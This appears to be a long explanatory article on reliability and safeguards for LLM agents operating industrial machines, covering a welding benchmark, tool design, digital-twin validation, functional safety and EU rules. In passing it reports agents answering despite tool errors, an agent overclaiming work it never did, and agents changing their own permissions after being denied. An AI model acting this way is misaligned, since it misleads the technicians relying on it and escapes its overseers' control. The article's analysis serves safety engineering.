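| Which sensor differs most between two welds? | Microphone | 17 |

Ordinary code calculated each correct answer from the same monitoring program, and an agent's answer had to match it exactly, so the program's own mistakes did not affect the scores. The program's surface network was only 57 percent accurate under tool conditions missing from its training data, so an agent with a perfect score could still misinform a technician about a real surface.

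In July 2026, six models attempted every question three times, making 18 attempts each and 108 in total. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 answered correctly every time, and o4-mini did so 17 times. GPT-4.1 mini was correct 12 times and GPT-4.1 only 7 times, or 39 percent. All six models had correctly answered simpler questions about a single weld, so they could use the tools. The errors came when a question required gathering readings from several welds.

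Some correct answers may also have come from incomplete work, because two of them are easy to reach by accident. Weld 12798 is the first in the list, so an agent that always names the first weld gets the surface question right. An agent that checks only one weld and finds a confident classification may answer, correctly, that no welds are doubtful.

### What went wrong in the 15 failures

The researchers then ran the questions again and logged the value that each tool call returned. This allowed a trace audit, in which they replayed the record of each failed run to find the decision that caused the failure. The audit covered four of the questions, for 72 attempts, and found 15 failures:

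- In 10, the agent never obtained the reading of a weld that decided the answer.
- In 4, it had the decisive reading but combined the values wrongly.
- In 1, it called a tool with invented arguments and answered despite the errors.

Every value the tools returned matched the one the right answer was based on. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini accounted for 13 of the 15 failures.

In nine failures, the agent loaded all eight welds before reading anything and ended by naming the first weld in the list. GPT-4.1 did this in all three attempts at finding the first weld whose tool was not new:

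1. It called `load_cycle` eight times in a row, once for each weld.
2. Each call replaced the weld in memory, so only the last one, 12970, remained.
3. It called `classify` once and received the result for 12970.
4. It answered 12798.

The right answer was 12891, because the first three welds had a new tool. The result in step 3 must have been "worn", since the other five welds all had a worn-tool probability of almost 1. The agent may have thought this result applied to the first weld. It had used only 9 of its 60 permitted tool calls and 3 of its 40 turns, so it could have checked the others.

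In the failure with invented arguments, o4-mini made up sensor values and passed them to `per_sensor_summary`, a tool that takes no arguments, in seven of eight calls. The harness rejected all seven with an explicit error, so the agent had a real summary for only one weld, but it still named a winner. o4-mini made the same mistake in its only failure in the main test, and in 87 calls when the researchers reworded the question. This habit is hard to see from its score of 17 out of 18.

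### Why a technician would believe the answer

A technician who asks for the first weld with a worn tool and receives "12798" has no reason to doubt it, because the number belongs to a real weld in the list and no tool has reported an error. The technician could find the mistake by checking which welds the agent had read, but then much of the benefit of asking an agent is lost. This answer could lead someone to inspect three welds unnecessarily. If an agent overlooked a worn tool instead, the production line might keep using that tool.

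The agent's own report may not reveal the gap either. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed payment software and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of them, and it missed two of the four defects researchers had planted.

Ajenifujah and colleagues therefore recommend auditing traces before an agent goes into use, and logging every tool call and its result afterwards. An older experiment shows how much a score can depend on what the test checks. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, scored the same 306 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash in two ways. A simple text comparison with stored reference answers passed 63.4 percent of the runs, but a program that checked the tools, their arguments, any changes they made and the values in the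 answer passed only 5.6 percent. The stored answers were especially poor because they described the task without giving its result. Checking against exact answers, as the welding study did, is a much stronger test, but it would still pass an agent that answered "12798" to the surface question without having read anything.

### One tool call at a time

Many models can request several tool calls in a single turn, which developers call parallel tool calling. According to *W&D* (2026), this reduces delay and cost because the agent needs fewer turns. But the model has to choose all the calls in a turn before it receives any of the results.

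*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes parallel calls as relatively safe when they only read information, but risky when they change something that other calls depend on. Calling `load_cycle` in parallel with the six tools that follow it is risky because, although it doesn't affect the welding machine, it changes which weld those tools describe.

In October 2026, Ajenifujah and colleagues disabled parallel calls for GPT-4.1, limiting it to one call per turn, and asked all six questions ten times each. It answered all 60 correctly, compared with 25 out of 60 under the default setting. Since nothing else changed, the model could evidently understand the questions and apply the rules. The researchers report this test only for GPT-4.1. Disabling parallel calls may not help o4-mini, whose invented arguments seem to have a different cause.

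OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-4.1* mentions "rare instances of parallel tool calls being incorrect" and suggests disabling the feature if it causes problems. In the welding test, the default setting led to 35 wrong answers out of 60. Checking the eight loading calls one by one would have revealed no errors, so this setting needs to be tested on whole tasks.

Calling tools one at a time probably costs more, because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. The study gives no cost for the runs without parallel calls, but in its other tests a question cost between 2 and 32 cents on average, depending on the model, which is little compared with the cost of replacing the wrong tool.

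### Tools with hidden state

The weld in memory is an example of hidden state, information that affects a tool's result but does not appear in the call. This design can be convenient for a programmer, who writes the loading and reading steps together, but an agent has to keep track of which weld is loaded.

Hidden state would be more dangerous in tools that move a machine. Suppose `select_station` chooses one of four clamps and `close_clamp`, which takes no arguments, closes the selected one. If an agent selects all four clamps in turn and then calls `close_clamp` four times, it will close the last clamp four times. Each call will correctly return success, but three parts will still be loose.

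The remedy that Ajenifujah and colleagues propose is to name the item in every call:

```text
With hidden state:  load_cycle(12891), then classify("tool")
With a named item:  classify(12891, "tool")
```

The order of the calls would then no longer matter, so an agent could safely make them in parallel. This redesign is untested on the welding questions. It would not stop an agent from omitting a weld or misapplying the rule, and six of the 15 failures did not end with the first weld in the list.

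An example from software gives the idea some support. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from Anthropic, describes a coding agent that made mistakes with relative file paths after moving to another folder, because the meaning of a relative path depends on the current folder. Engineers changed the tool to require the full path every time, and the guide says the model then used it "flawlessly", but gives no figures.

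MCP has moved in the same direction. Its July 2026 version removed sessions, which let a server keep information between calls without the model passing it back. Alexander (2026) explains in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that clients started and ended sessions at different times. Some opened a new session for every tool call, so anything the server had stored was gone by the next one. A server that needs to keep information between calls can now give the model an identifier to pass back, as with the job numbers and shopping baskets described earlier. But a programmer can still write a server that keeps the last loaded weld in its own memory, so the new version of MCP doesn't fix the welding tools by itself.

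Alexander concedes that a model may copy an identifier wrongly, or lose it when the harness shortens a long conversation. A small slip in a weld number could produce a valid reading for a different weld. Each reply should repeat the number so that the agent and anyone who reads the log can match the reading to its weld.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) argues that without a redesign, even stronger reasoning cannot guarantee the right next step if two situations need different actions but look the same through the tools. With the welding tools, however, an agent could work out which weld was in memory from its own last loading call, and the three Claude models answered all 54 of their questions correctly. This method would fail if two agents shared the same memory, because neither agent's conversation would contain the other's calls.

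Newer models can also go wrong because of how the harness delivers a result. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using a chemistry simulator that always gives the same output for the same input. The harness either put the simulator's report directly into the conversation or saved it as a file and gave the agent a table of contents. When the report was saved as a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left it unopened in 42 to 60 percent of runs. They usually read a second file that they had told the simulator to write, which contained the same results with more digits.

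In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, truncated the number to 2.750 and chose the wrong answer. When the researchers kept the simulation the same and changed only how the results were delivered, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points. An instruction to round correctly did not help, but an instruction to answer from the report restored GPT-5.2's earlier accuracy. A factory agent could make the same mistake with a measurement close to a tolerance limit.

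### Would a short script be better?

A short script can answer all six welding questions exactly and costs almost nothing to run. Ajenifujah and colleagues, who used such a script to produce the correct answers, acknowledge this objection to using an agent. They reply that an agent accepts requests in ordinary language, without anyone writing a rule for each one beforehand, and that their test measures how much accuracy users lose and how much money they spend for this flexibility.

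The reply is reasonable, but the study measures only the drawbacks of flexibility, not its benefits. The researchers had already coded the rule for each of the six questions, so none was the kind of unexpected request that would justify an agent. For a question that technicians ask every shift, an engineer should give the model the script as a tool, so that the model only has to recognise the question and pass on the list of welds.

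For unexpected questions, a tool could return the readings for every listed weld at once, and the model would apply the rule. Ajenifujah and colleagues suggest a similar division of work but have not tested it. Such a tool should prevent most of the failures in which an agent missed a weld, but not the four in which the agent had the decisive reading and still gave the wrong answer.

### How far the welding results apply

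The agents in this study only gave advice and could repeat any reading without harm. None of them controlled the welding machine, so the results do not show how often an agent would send machine commands in the wrong order. The study also covered one process and one set of tools. Each question involved at most eight welds, and a model that is reliable at that number may not be reliable with 800.

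The worst results came from two old GPT-4.1 models, neither of which reasons at length before acting. The version in OpenAI's guide dates from April 2025. When the researchers reworded three of the questions, the Claude models made 11 errors in 243 attempts, all on the question about the most worn tool. In that question, five welds had almost the same probability and the right answer depended on differences of a few billionths, so these errors are weak evidence of whether the agents had checked every weld.

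Newer agents still miss items in other kinds of work. *MExAS* (2026) tested agents on searches that require finding every matching item. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex often failed to find them all, and Claude Code could be much less efficient than a simple program that searched exhaustively.

Orchestration errors are also common in industrial maintenance. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 39 tools and 99 tasks about equipment such as engines, bearings and batteries. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 80.8 percent of the tasks. In most failures, the agents made correct calls in the wrong order. Malformed calls came mostly from smaller models and were rare in the strongest ones.

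## Which errors can safeguards outside the model catch?

An agent that overlooks a weld or misreads "drop speed 5" will sometimes send a machine the wrong command. Ordinary software, the machine's controller or a person can block that command before it does damage, however the model reached its decision. But each of these safeguards checks the command against something specific, such as a limit, a sensor reading or a simulation, and the machine will carry out a wrong command that passes every check.

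Here are the safeguards for a drilling cell, in roughly the order a command meets them:

| Safeguard | An error it stops | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that only read | An agent starts the drill when asked only for a report | The agent misreports a reading and a technician acts on it |
| Hiding actions that are impossible now | Drilling while the clamp is open | Drilling the wrong part once the clamp has closed |
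| Range and precondition checks | A 60 mm hole on a drill limited to 50 mm | An 8 mm hole where the order calls for 10 mm |
| Trial in a simulation | A path that runs the drill into the clamp | A collision with a bolt missing from the simulation |
| Human approval | An order for 5,000 parts instead of 50 | A misplaced hole that the approver overlooks |
| The controller's state machine | A second start while the drill is running | A second start after the drill has returned to idle |
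| Interlock | The spindle starting while the guard is open | A ruined part behind a closed guard |
| Emergency stop | Further movement after somebody sees a problem | Damage done before anybody reaches the button |

### A command that is valid, safe and wrong

Suppose the work order specifies a 10 mm hole and the agent requests 8 mm. The tool exists, the clamp is closed, the diameter is within range, the simulation shows no collision and the guard is shut. Every automatic safeguard in the table accepts the command, because the drill can make an 8 mm hole safely and none of the safeguards checks the diameter against the work order.

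A factory can add it. If the work order is in a database, the MCP server can compare each request with it before anything moves:

```python
def check_against_order(request, order):
    hole = order.holes.get(request.hole_id)
    if hole is None:
        return "Rejected: the work order has no such hole."
    if request.diameter_mm != hole.diameter_mm:
        return f"Rejected: the order specifies {hole.diameter_mm} mm."
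    return "OK"
```

The server should identify the order itself, for example by scanning a code on the part in the clamp. If the agent supplied the order number, it could give the wrong one and still pass the check.

Software can reject a command that conflicts with the customer's order, but only on details that somebody has written down. An unusual request, which is the best reason to use an agent, may have no order to compare with, and an order may contain a mistake. In those cases, the remaining protection is a person who knows what the customer wanted, or an inspection of the first part before the machine makes the rest.

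### Restricting the agent's tools

An agent that has only read-only tools, as in the welding study, cannot move a machine. MCP's read-only hint describes a tool but doesn't stop it from writing, so the server should log in to the machine with an account without write permission.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA favours an even stricter separation. Its *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published with other US agencies and partners in six other countries, covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving the system lasting access to that network. An agent connected this way could advise on how to run a drill but could not operate it.

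If the agent needs to operate the machine, the harness can hide tools that the agent shouldn't use in the machine's current state. For example, the harness can leave `drill_hole` out of the list it sends to the model while the clamp is open. This reduces failed calls, but the clamp may open after the harness sends the list, so the server still has to check the clamp when the call arrives. The harness should also include the reason the tool is missing in its summary of the machine's state. Otherwise, the agent may conclude that the cell has no drill.

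Server checks can also enforce rules that connect two tools. In the Hamburg drilling experiment, the rule to look up the spindle speed before drilling existed only as a text instruction to the model. An engineer could instead have the lookup return a record number and make `drill_hole` accept that number in place of a speed. The server would then read the speed from its own record, so the agent couldn't skip the lookup or change the result, although it could still look up the wrong material.

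### Simulating an action before carrying it out

A range check examines one value at a time, but some commands are harmful only because of what happens next. Opening a valve may be fine by itself and overfill a tank two minutes later. Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz at Imperial College London have developed a method that tests such actions in a simulation. An early version appeared in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024), and the basic loop has stayed the same:

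1. Monitoring software detects that the plant has left its normal range.
2. A language model proposes an action.
3. A digital twin, which is a simulation of the plant, runs that action.
4. A validator compares the outcome with the plant's limits.
5. If the outcome is unacceptable, the reason for the rejection goes into a new prompt and the model tries again.
6. If no proposal passes within a set limit, a fixed fallback program or a human operator takes over.

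#### Routes through a state machine

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, began with an abstract test in which the model had to find a route through a randomly generated finite state machine, from a state representing a fault to one representing normal operation. They generated 20 machines of each of ten sizes, ranging from 4 states and 4 permitted moves to 25 states and 300 moves.

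The "simulation" here only checked whether each move in the proposed route was on the permitted list. After a rejection, the model could try again up to five times. These are the ranges across the ten sizes:

| Model | Valid route at the first attempt | Valid route within the retry limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80–100% | 100% | 2.7–4.3 s |
| GPT-4o mini | 70–100% | 100% | 1.7–3.1 s |
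| Llama 3.2 3B | 25–95% | 30–95% | 4.0–36.9 s |

The two OpenAI models averaged at most 0.58 retries per machine at any size, while Llama averaged up to 3.6. On the largest machines, retries raised Llama's success rate only from 25 to 30 percent. The researchers report that most retries repeated a route the model had already tried, although the prompt said to avoid it. Even a validator that reliably rejects bad proposals may therefore not get a good one from the model.

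The experiment is good evidence that feedback can correct a capable model, but it does not show that this task needs a language model. Given a complete list of permitted moves, an ordinary search algorithm finds the shortest route every time, almost instantly. GPT-4o's routes were, on average, up to half a step longer than the shortest.

#### Two heaters and a fan

The researchers ran their next test on real hardware. A fan blew on one of two small laboratory heaters, and the model had to set the power of both to keep their average temperature at a target. The researchers compared the model with a PID controller, the standard formula that continually adjusts an output according to the measured error.

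On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees and the PID controller 0.76. In a simulation of the heaters, the error was 0.62 degrees for GPT-3.5, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.21 for the PID controller. The paper's abstract calls the performance of the two methods "similar", which is fair for the real heaters but overstated for the simulation, where GPT-3.5's error was about three times the PID controller's.

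Delay was a bigger problem. A decision took 34 seconds on average with the real heaters and 73 seconds at worst, compared with an average of 12 seconds in the simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz explain that they could pause the simulated heaters while the model worked, but the real ones kept warming up. The temperatures then no longer matched what the model expected from its older readings, which led to more rejections and longer delays.

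The model's own predictions were not accurate enough to replace a simulation. In one example, its predicted temperature was 0.1 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that PID control remains the best choice where timing is tight, and that language models are better suited to supervising or advising.

#### A mixing plant and a reactor

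The next version followed a framework set out in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) and used more realistic plants. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), Vyas, Gill and colleagues simulated two of them. One was a mixing rig at Helmut Schmidt University with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. The other was a stirred reactor, a tank in which chemicals react and release heat that a cooling system must remove.

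One agent chose the state the plant should move to, and another chose the pumps, valves or target values to get there. Both received a structured description of the plant, including its connections and permitted actions. The validator was mainly ordinary code that checked the simulated outcome for broken limits, blocked interlocks and slow recovery. Each model faced each fault ten times:

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
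|---|---|---|
| Mixing: pump failed | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: pump weakened | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing: blockage | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling surface fouled | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: pump weakened | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4.1 mini solved every mixing fault without a retry. When the cooling valve was stuck, it needed about two retries on average. GPT-4o mini never recovered from the stuck valve when it needed a retry, and most of its failures with that fault came from reaching the limit of five retries.

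In the test with the weakened mixing pump, GPT-4o mini switched on every pump and valve that the plan required, but often also switched on the main pump, which the plan had ruled out. This error accounted for 71 of its 184 activations. The validator could reject these commands because the plant description listed what each state permitted. A simpler remedy, which Vyas and colleagues also suggest, is to offer the agent only the pumps and valves that the chosen plan allows.

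In the reactor test, the researchers counted a run as a failure whenever the fixed fallback program had to take over, even if the plant kept running. A failed run was therefore not necessarily dangerous, so the success rates are a poor measure of the plant's safety, though a fair measure of the model's performance.

Individual decisions took 2 to 3.5 seconds, and whole runs averaged 33 to 52 seconds depending on the plant and model. That is fast enough for a tank that fills over minutes. For processes that need a response within milliseconds, Vyas and colleagues suggest working out the responses in advance.

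#### What the simulation misses

A digital twin can test an action only against faults that somebody has modelled. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their method assumes that the simulation represents the plant well. They ran their experiments entirely in simulation, so they did not test what happens when, for example, a real pipe is narrower than the model assumes. The agents also received the fault's identity from the monitoring software, so they did not have to diagnose it.

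Silent faults can make the simulation wrong too. If a sensor reports that a full tank is half empty, the simulation starts with a half-empty tank and approves a command to add more liquid.

A validator can also approve an action that the factory's manager would not choose. When the reactor's cooling surface was fouled, the agent kept the temperature down by reducing the flow of chemicals, which also reduced production. This was a sensible emergency response, and the validator confirmed that the plant could run safely, but the validator did not check whether the plant should keep running. The manager might have preferred to stop and clean the reactor.

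### How much can a human approver catch?

A human approver can catch a wrong command that passes every automatic check, because they may know what the customer wanted. The approval request has to make the mistake visible, for example by showing "Hole 3: agent requests 8 mm, order specifies 10 mm" instead of just "Approve drill_hole?"

Having an operator approve every tool call is rarely practical. The simplest order in the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues takes at least 18 calls. At 100 such orders in an eight-hour shift, the operator would have to approve at least 1,800 calls, or about one every 16 seconds, and confirmation fatigue would soon set in. It makes more sense for the operator to approve a whole sequence once, and to approve steps separately only where a mistake would be expensive or permanent.

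CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the machine's state to trigger points where a person has to intervene. It also warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

Limiting the agent to advice can give approvers more time. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for titanium rotor blades, which have curved surfaces and tight tolerances. The system combines simulations of the cutting process with scans of 16 finished blades to estimate why the surface deviates from the design.

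An agent chooses which analyses to run, but fixed software tools do all the calculations. A "critic" agent then checks whether the proposed correction is physically plausible, stays within safety bounds and has a traceable source for its figures. If the proposal fails any of these checks, the critic sends it back or refers the case to a person. A person also reviews every accepted proposal before it goes into the software that plans the cutting path.

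In simulation, the corrections reduced the predicted deviation from roughly 0.25 mm to 0.025 mm over most of the blade, but this reduction was not measured on a corrected blade. In a separate test of using several tools in order, the system's success rate was up to 87.5 percentage points higher than that of a single model with the same tools. The arrangement suits machining well because nothing is cut while the engineer considers the advice.

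### Should the model act live or write a program?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should choose actions while a machine is running. The model could instead write a program that engineers simulate and review, then run without the model.

The argument for using agents in live operation is that they could help with faults nobody has planned for. Vyas and Mercangöz argue that rare faults are especially hard for operators, who have little experience of them and must act under time pressure, often during a flood of alarms. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes another live system, in which agents respond to events in a modular production plant through its digital twin. Training the models further on control tasks made their commands more accurate.

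But the simulation that makes live operation safer also weakens this argument. If engineers have modelled a fault well enough to test a response, they can also work out that response in advance and review it without time pressure. Unforeseen faults are the best reason to have a live agent, but engineers can't use the simulation to test how the agent would respond to them.

Supporters of live agents can reply that modelling each fault is much less work than preparing a response to every combination. The mixing rig has five modelled faults and eight normal states, so it has only 40 single-fault cases. A plant with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs, before counting the states in which each pair could occur. A simulation might handle many of those pairs even if nobody had written responses to them. This is a good argument for using live agents in large plants, but Vyas and colleagues have not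 yet tested their method on one.

Programs written in advance have a different advantage: engineers can test exactly what will run. Köhle and colleagues proposed this for their simulated factory, and Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe an assistant for writing PLC programs. It has four levels of access:

- Advice: the model answers questions in text.
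- Code: it writes a program when the engineer requests one.
- Compilation: the engineer starts a check that the code follows the rules of the programming language.
- Deployment: the engineer confirms that the program should go to the PLC.

Kersting and Benndorf of the German research organisation Fraunhofer demonstrated the assistant on a machine that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. The engineer requested a new sequence of discs, compiled the code and loaded it onto the PLC. For the program to be written, the researchers had to give the model both a list of the machine's signals and an explanation of where the disc magazines were, which way the belt ran and in what order the discs reached the sorting cylinders.

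They have not yet measured how often the assistant's programs work, but they summarise results from earlier systems, which often failed. In one, feedback from a compiler and other checking software raised the success rate from 47 to 72 percent. Another, which used GPT-4o, produced a program that passed verification for 68 percent of easy tasks and 42 percent of medium ones.

Successful compilation is weak evidence that a program is correct, because a program that puts red discs in the chrome box can still compile. But an engineer can run the program with 100 test discs, find the mistake and correct it once. The same test is weaker evidence about an agent, because the agent may choose differently on the next disc.

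A reviewed program is a better choice than a live agent for orders that a factory repeats. The agent is more useful for diagnosing an unexpected fault and proposing a response. If the simulation does not cover the fault, the machine should wait in its safe state until a person approves the response.

### Why functional safety stays separate

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control functions working correctly. A typical example is an interlock, a fixed rule that blocks an unsafe action, such as starting a spindle while its guard is open, no matter who requests it. Engineers keep these functions outside the model.

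A model can be too slow to stop a moving part in time, but an interlock can act without waiting for the model's answer. In the reactor tests, GPT-4.1 mini took about 2.1 seconds to choose an action. A part moving at one metre per second travels more than two metres in that time.

No one can yet show that a language model is reliable enough to perform a safety function. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, defines four levels of reliability. Even the lowest requires a safety function in continuous use to average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years on one machine. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in all 50 of its runs with mixing faults, but that result is still consistent with a true failure rate of almost 6 percent per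 run.

Engineers can avoid long tests of a simple safety circuit because they can list its parts, look up how often each one fails and analyse what happens when it does. They have no comparable method for a language model, and the supplier may replace the model within months.

Separating the safety system from the ordinary controls limits the harm a control mistake can do. IEC 61511, a standard for process plants such as refineries, covers the systems that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. It requires any ordinary control system that does not itself meet the standard to be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. Vyas and Mercangöz name IEC 61511 among the standards that agents in regulated plants will have to satisfy.

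An agent may read that an interlock has stopped the drill, but it should have no tool that resets or bypasses the interlock. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, some agents that were denied permission changed the permissions, once the researchers allowed them to. The agent should also have no tool that rewrites the state of the controller's ordinary state machine.

### What do official guidance and the law require?

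| Document | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance on AI in operational technology | Voluntary | Published on 3 December 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Binding | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU amendment on AI in machinery | Binding | New AI safety requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 |

#### The CISA guidance

CISA and its partners wrote their guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, but most of it would also make sense in a factory. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information.

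The guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, though it does not rule out live agents. Operators should first consider whether an established technology would do the job. If they do use AI, they should test it on test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production. They should also set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and log the AI's actions under its own identity, which would let an investigator distinguish an agent's command from an operator's.

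#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for machinery sold or put into service in the EU. An older directive from 2006 remains in force until the regulation applies. Several of the new requirements matter for a machine connected to an agent:

- Connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
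- Neither a fault in the control system nor an error in its logic may lead to a hazardous situation.
- The machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command.
- Starting normally requires somebody to operate a control deliberately. In automatic mode, the machine may start without this if doing so creates no hazard.
- With limited exceptions, the machine needs an emergency stop, which must work in every operating mode. Releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one, and it may not replace other protective measures.

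Further rules apply to machines whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving" and whose makers intend them to work more or less independently. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year. Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour must go through special procedures to show that they comply.

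The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether these rules cover a language model that no longer learns once installed. Keeping the model out of safety functions avoids part of this uncertainty. The general requirements for control systems apply in either case.

The regulation mainly protects people and, where appropriate, property and the environment. None of these requirements ensures that an agent drills the right hole, so a machine could comply fully and still produce a thousand parts with 8 mm holes instead of 10 mm ones.

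#### The dispute over AI in machinery

In July 2026 the European Union changed its rules so that the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to AI used as a safety component in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The stated aim is to avoid overlapping rules while keeping a consistent level of protection.

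Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change "so concerning" because workers can suffer serious injury or death when such AI fails. The AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products also start on 2 August 2028, so the amendment does not by itself create a gap in time. Whether it weakens protection depends on what the Commission writes into the new requirements and whether they are ready by then.

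## How reliable are these systems, and why is that still hard to show?

The simplest order in the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues takes 18 tool calls. If an agent gets each call right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it completes the whole order with a probability of 0.99¹⁸, or about 83 percent. Roughly one order in six fails. The same calculation for other orders gives these success rates:

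| Calls that are right | Order of 5 calls | Order of 18 calls | Order of 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 83.5% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

To complete 99 percent of its 18-call orders, the agent would have to get about 99.94 percent of its calls right, which allows one wrong call in roughly 1,800.

### When errors share a cause, or the agent repairs them

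Real errors are often not independent. Suppose each order takes 18 calls, and an agent misunderstands one order in 100 and gets all its calls wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. It gets 99 percent of its calls right and completes 99 percent of its orders. If errors were independent, the same share of correct calls would mean completing only about 83 percent of orders. A factory therefore can't use the share of correct calls alone to work out how many orders will succeed.

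Shared causes also make retries less useful. If an agent failed 1 percent of orders by chance, the first attempt and the retry would both fail for only 1 order in 10,000. But if the cause is a wrong entry in the material table, the retry fails too, and so does every other order for that material.

If the agent notices and repairs half of its wrong calls, the success rate for an 18-call order rises from 83 to 91 percent. If it repairs nine in ten, the rate rises to 98 percent. Reaching 99 percent would require repairing about 94 percent of wrong calls. These figures are optimistic because repairs need extra calls that can also go wrong, and some errors, such as a misplaced hole, cannot be repaired.

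### How much do ten successful runs show?

An agent that fails one order in four has about a 6 percent chance of completing ten in a row. Ten successes in ten runs therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true success rate is above about 74 percent. For the four successes in the Hamburg drilling experiment, that bound would drop to about 47 percent, even if the four scenarios counted as repeats of one task. Ajenifujah and colleagues observe that many studies of manufacturing agents report one curated demonstration instead of a systematic comparison.

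After n runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if one fails. At ten minutes per order, 3,000 runs would keep a machine busy day and night for about three weeks.

Each of the three arrangements that Köhle and colleagues compared completed the first five challenges in all 50 of its runs, which suggests a failure rate below about 6 percent for each. But that limit applies only to those five orders in that simulation. Even 3,000 runs of one order would provide almost no evidence about an order for an unfamiliar material, so the test orders have to vary as much as the real ones.

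An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a score for consistency. For each task, p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and the score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. Suppose two agents each complete half of their orders. One always succeeds at drilling and always fails at milling, so it scores 1. The other succeeds half the time at both, so it scores 0. The first agent is more useful because the factory can use it for drilling and not for milling.

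An agent can succeed repeatedly at the same task and still choose different settings each time. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews tests of agents for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a thin coating by exposing a surface to different gases in turn. In one test on a simulated machine, an agent had to find the shortest exposure times that would still produce a nearly full layer. Over ten runs from the same starting conditions, it almost always reported success and the layers were close to full, but the exposure times it chose varied considerably. On a production line, an unnecessarily long exposure would waste gas and machine time on every part.

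### The Stuttgart production system

Researchers at the University of Stuttgart have run two of the larger tests, both based on a modular production system in their laboratory. In the first, Xia, Shenoy and colleagues (*Towards autonomous system*, 2023) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a written description of the modules and their skills and had it plan the production steps. One request concerned a wooden nameplate that a customer had returned because the painted logo was missing from the back. The model planned to fetch the nameplate from storage, take it to the painting module, print the logo, inspect the result and put the nameplate back.

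The researchers evaluated 50 plans, of which 96 percent could run without an error, 88 percent would make the right product, and only 6 percent contained no unnecessary steps. The gap between the first two figures matters most for a factory, because about four of the 50 plans would have run without an error but not made the right product.

It is unclear how varied these 50 plans were. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, the 2026 dissertation of the study's first author, describes 50 distinct user tasks and reports that the system executed 88 percent of the plans successfully, but the preprint of the 2023 paper describes 50 samples generated for a single example. If all 50 plans answered one request, the result would mainly measure consistency rather than performance across a range of orders. Either way, 44 successes out of 50 could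 plausibly reflect a true success rate from 76 to 94 percent.

The second test was of single control decisions. For *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (2024), Xia, Jazdi and colleagues had a person operate the production system by hand while software recorded the events and commands. This produced 100 cases, each with a history of events and one correct next command. The model's written instructions covered what to do in the 68 routine cases but not in the other 32, which involved unexpected events such as a missing part or a failed sensor.

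| Model | All 100 cases | 68 routine cases | 32 unexpected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 100% | 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 87% | 50% |
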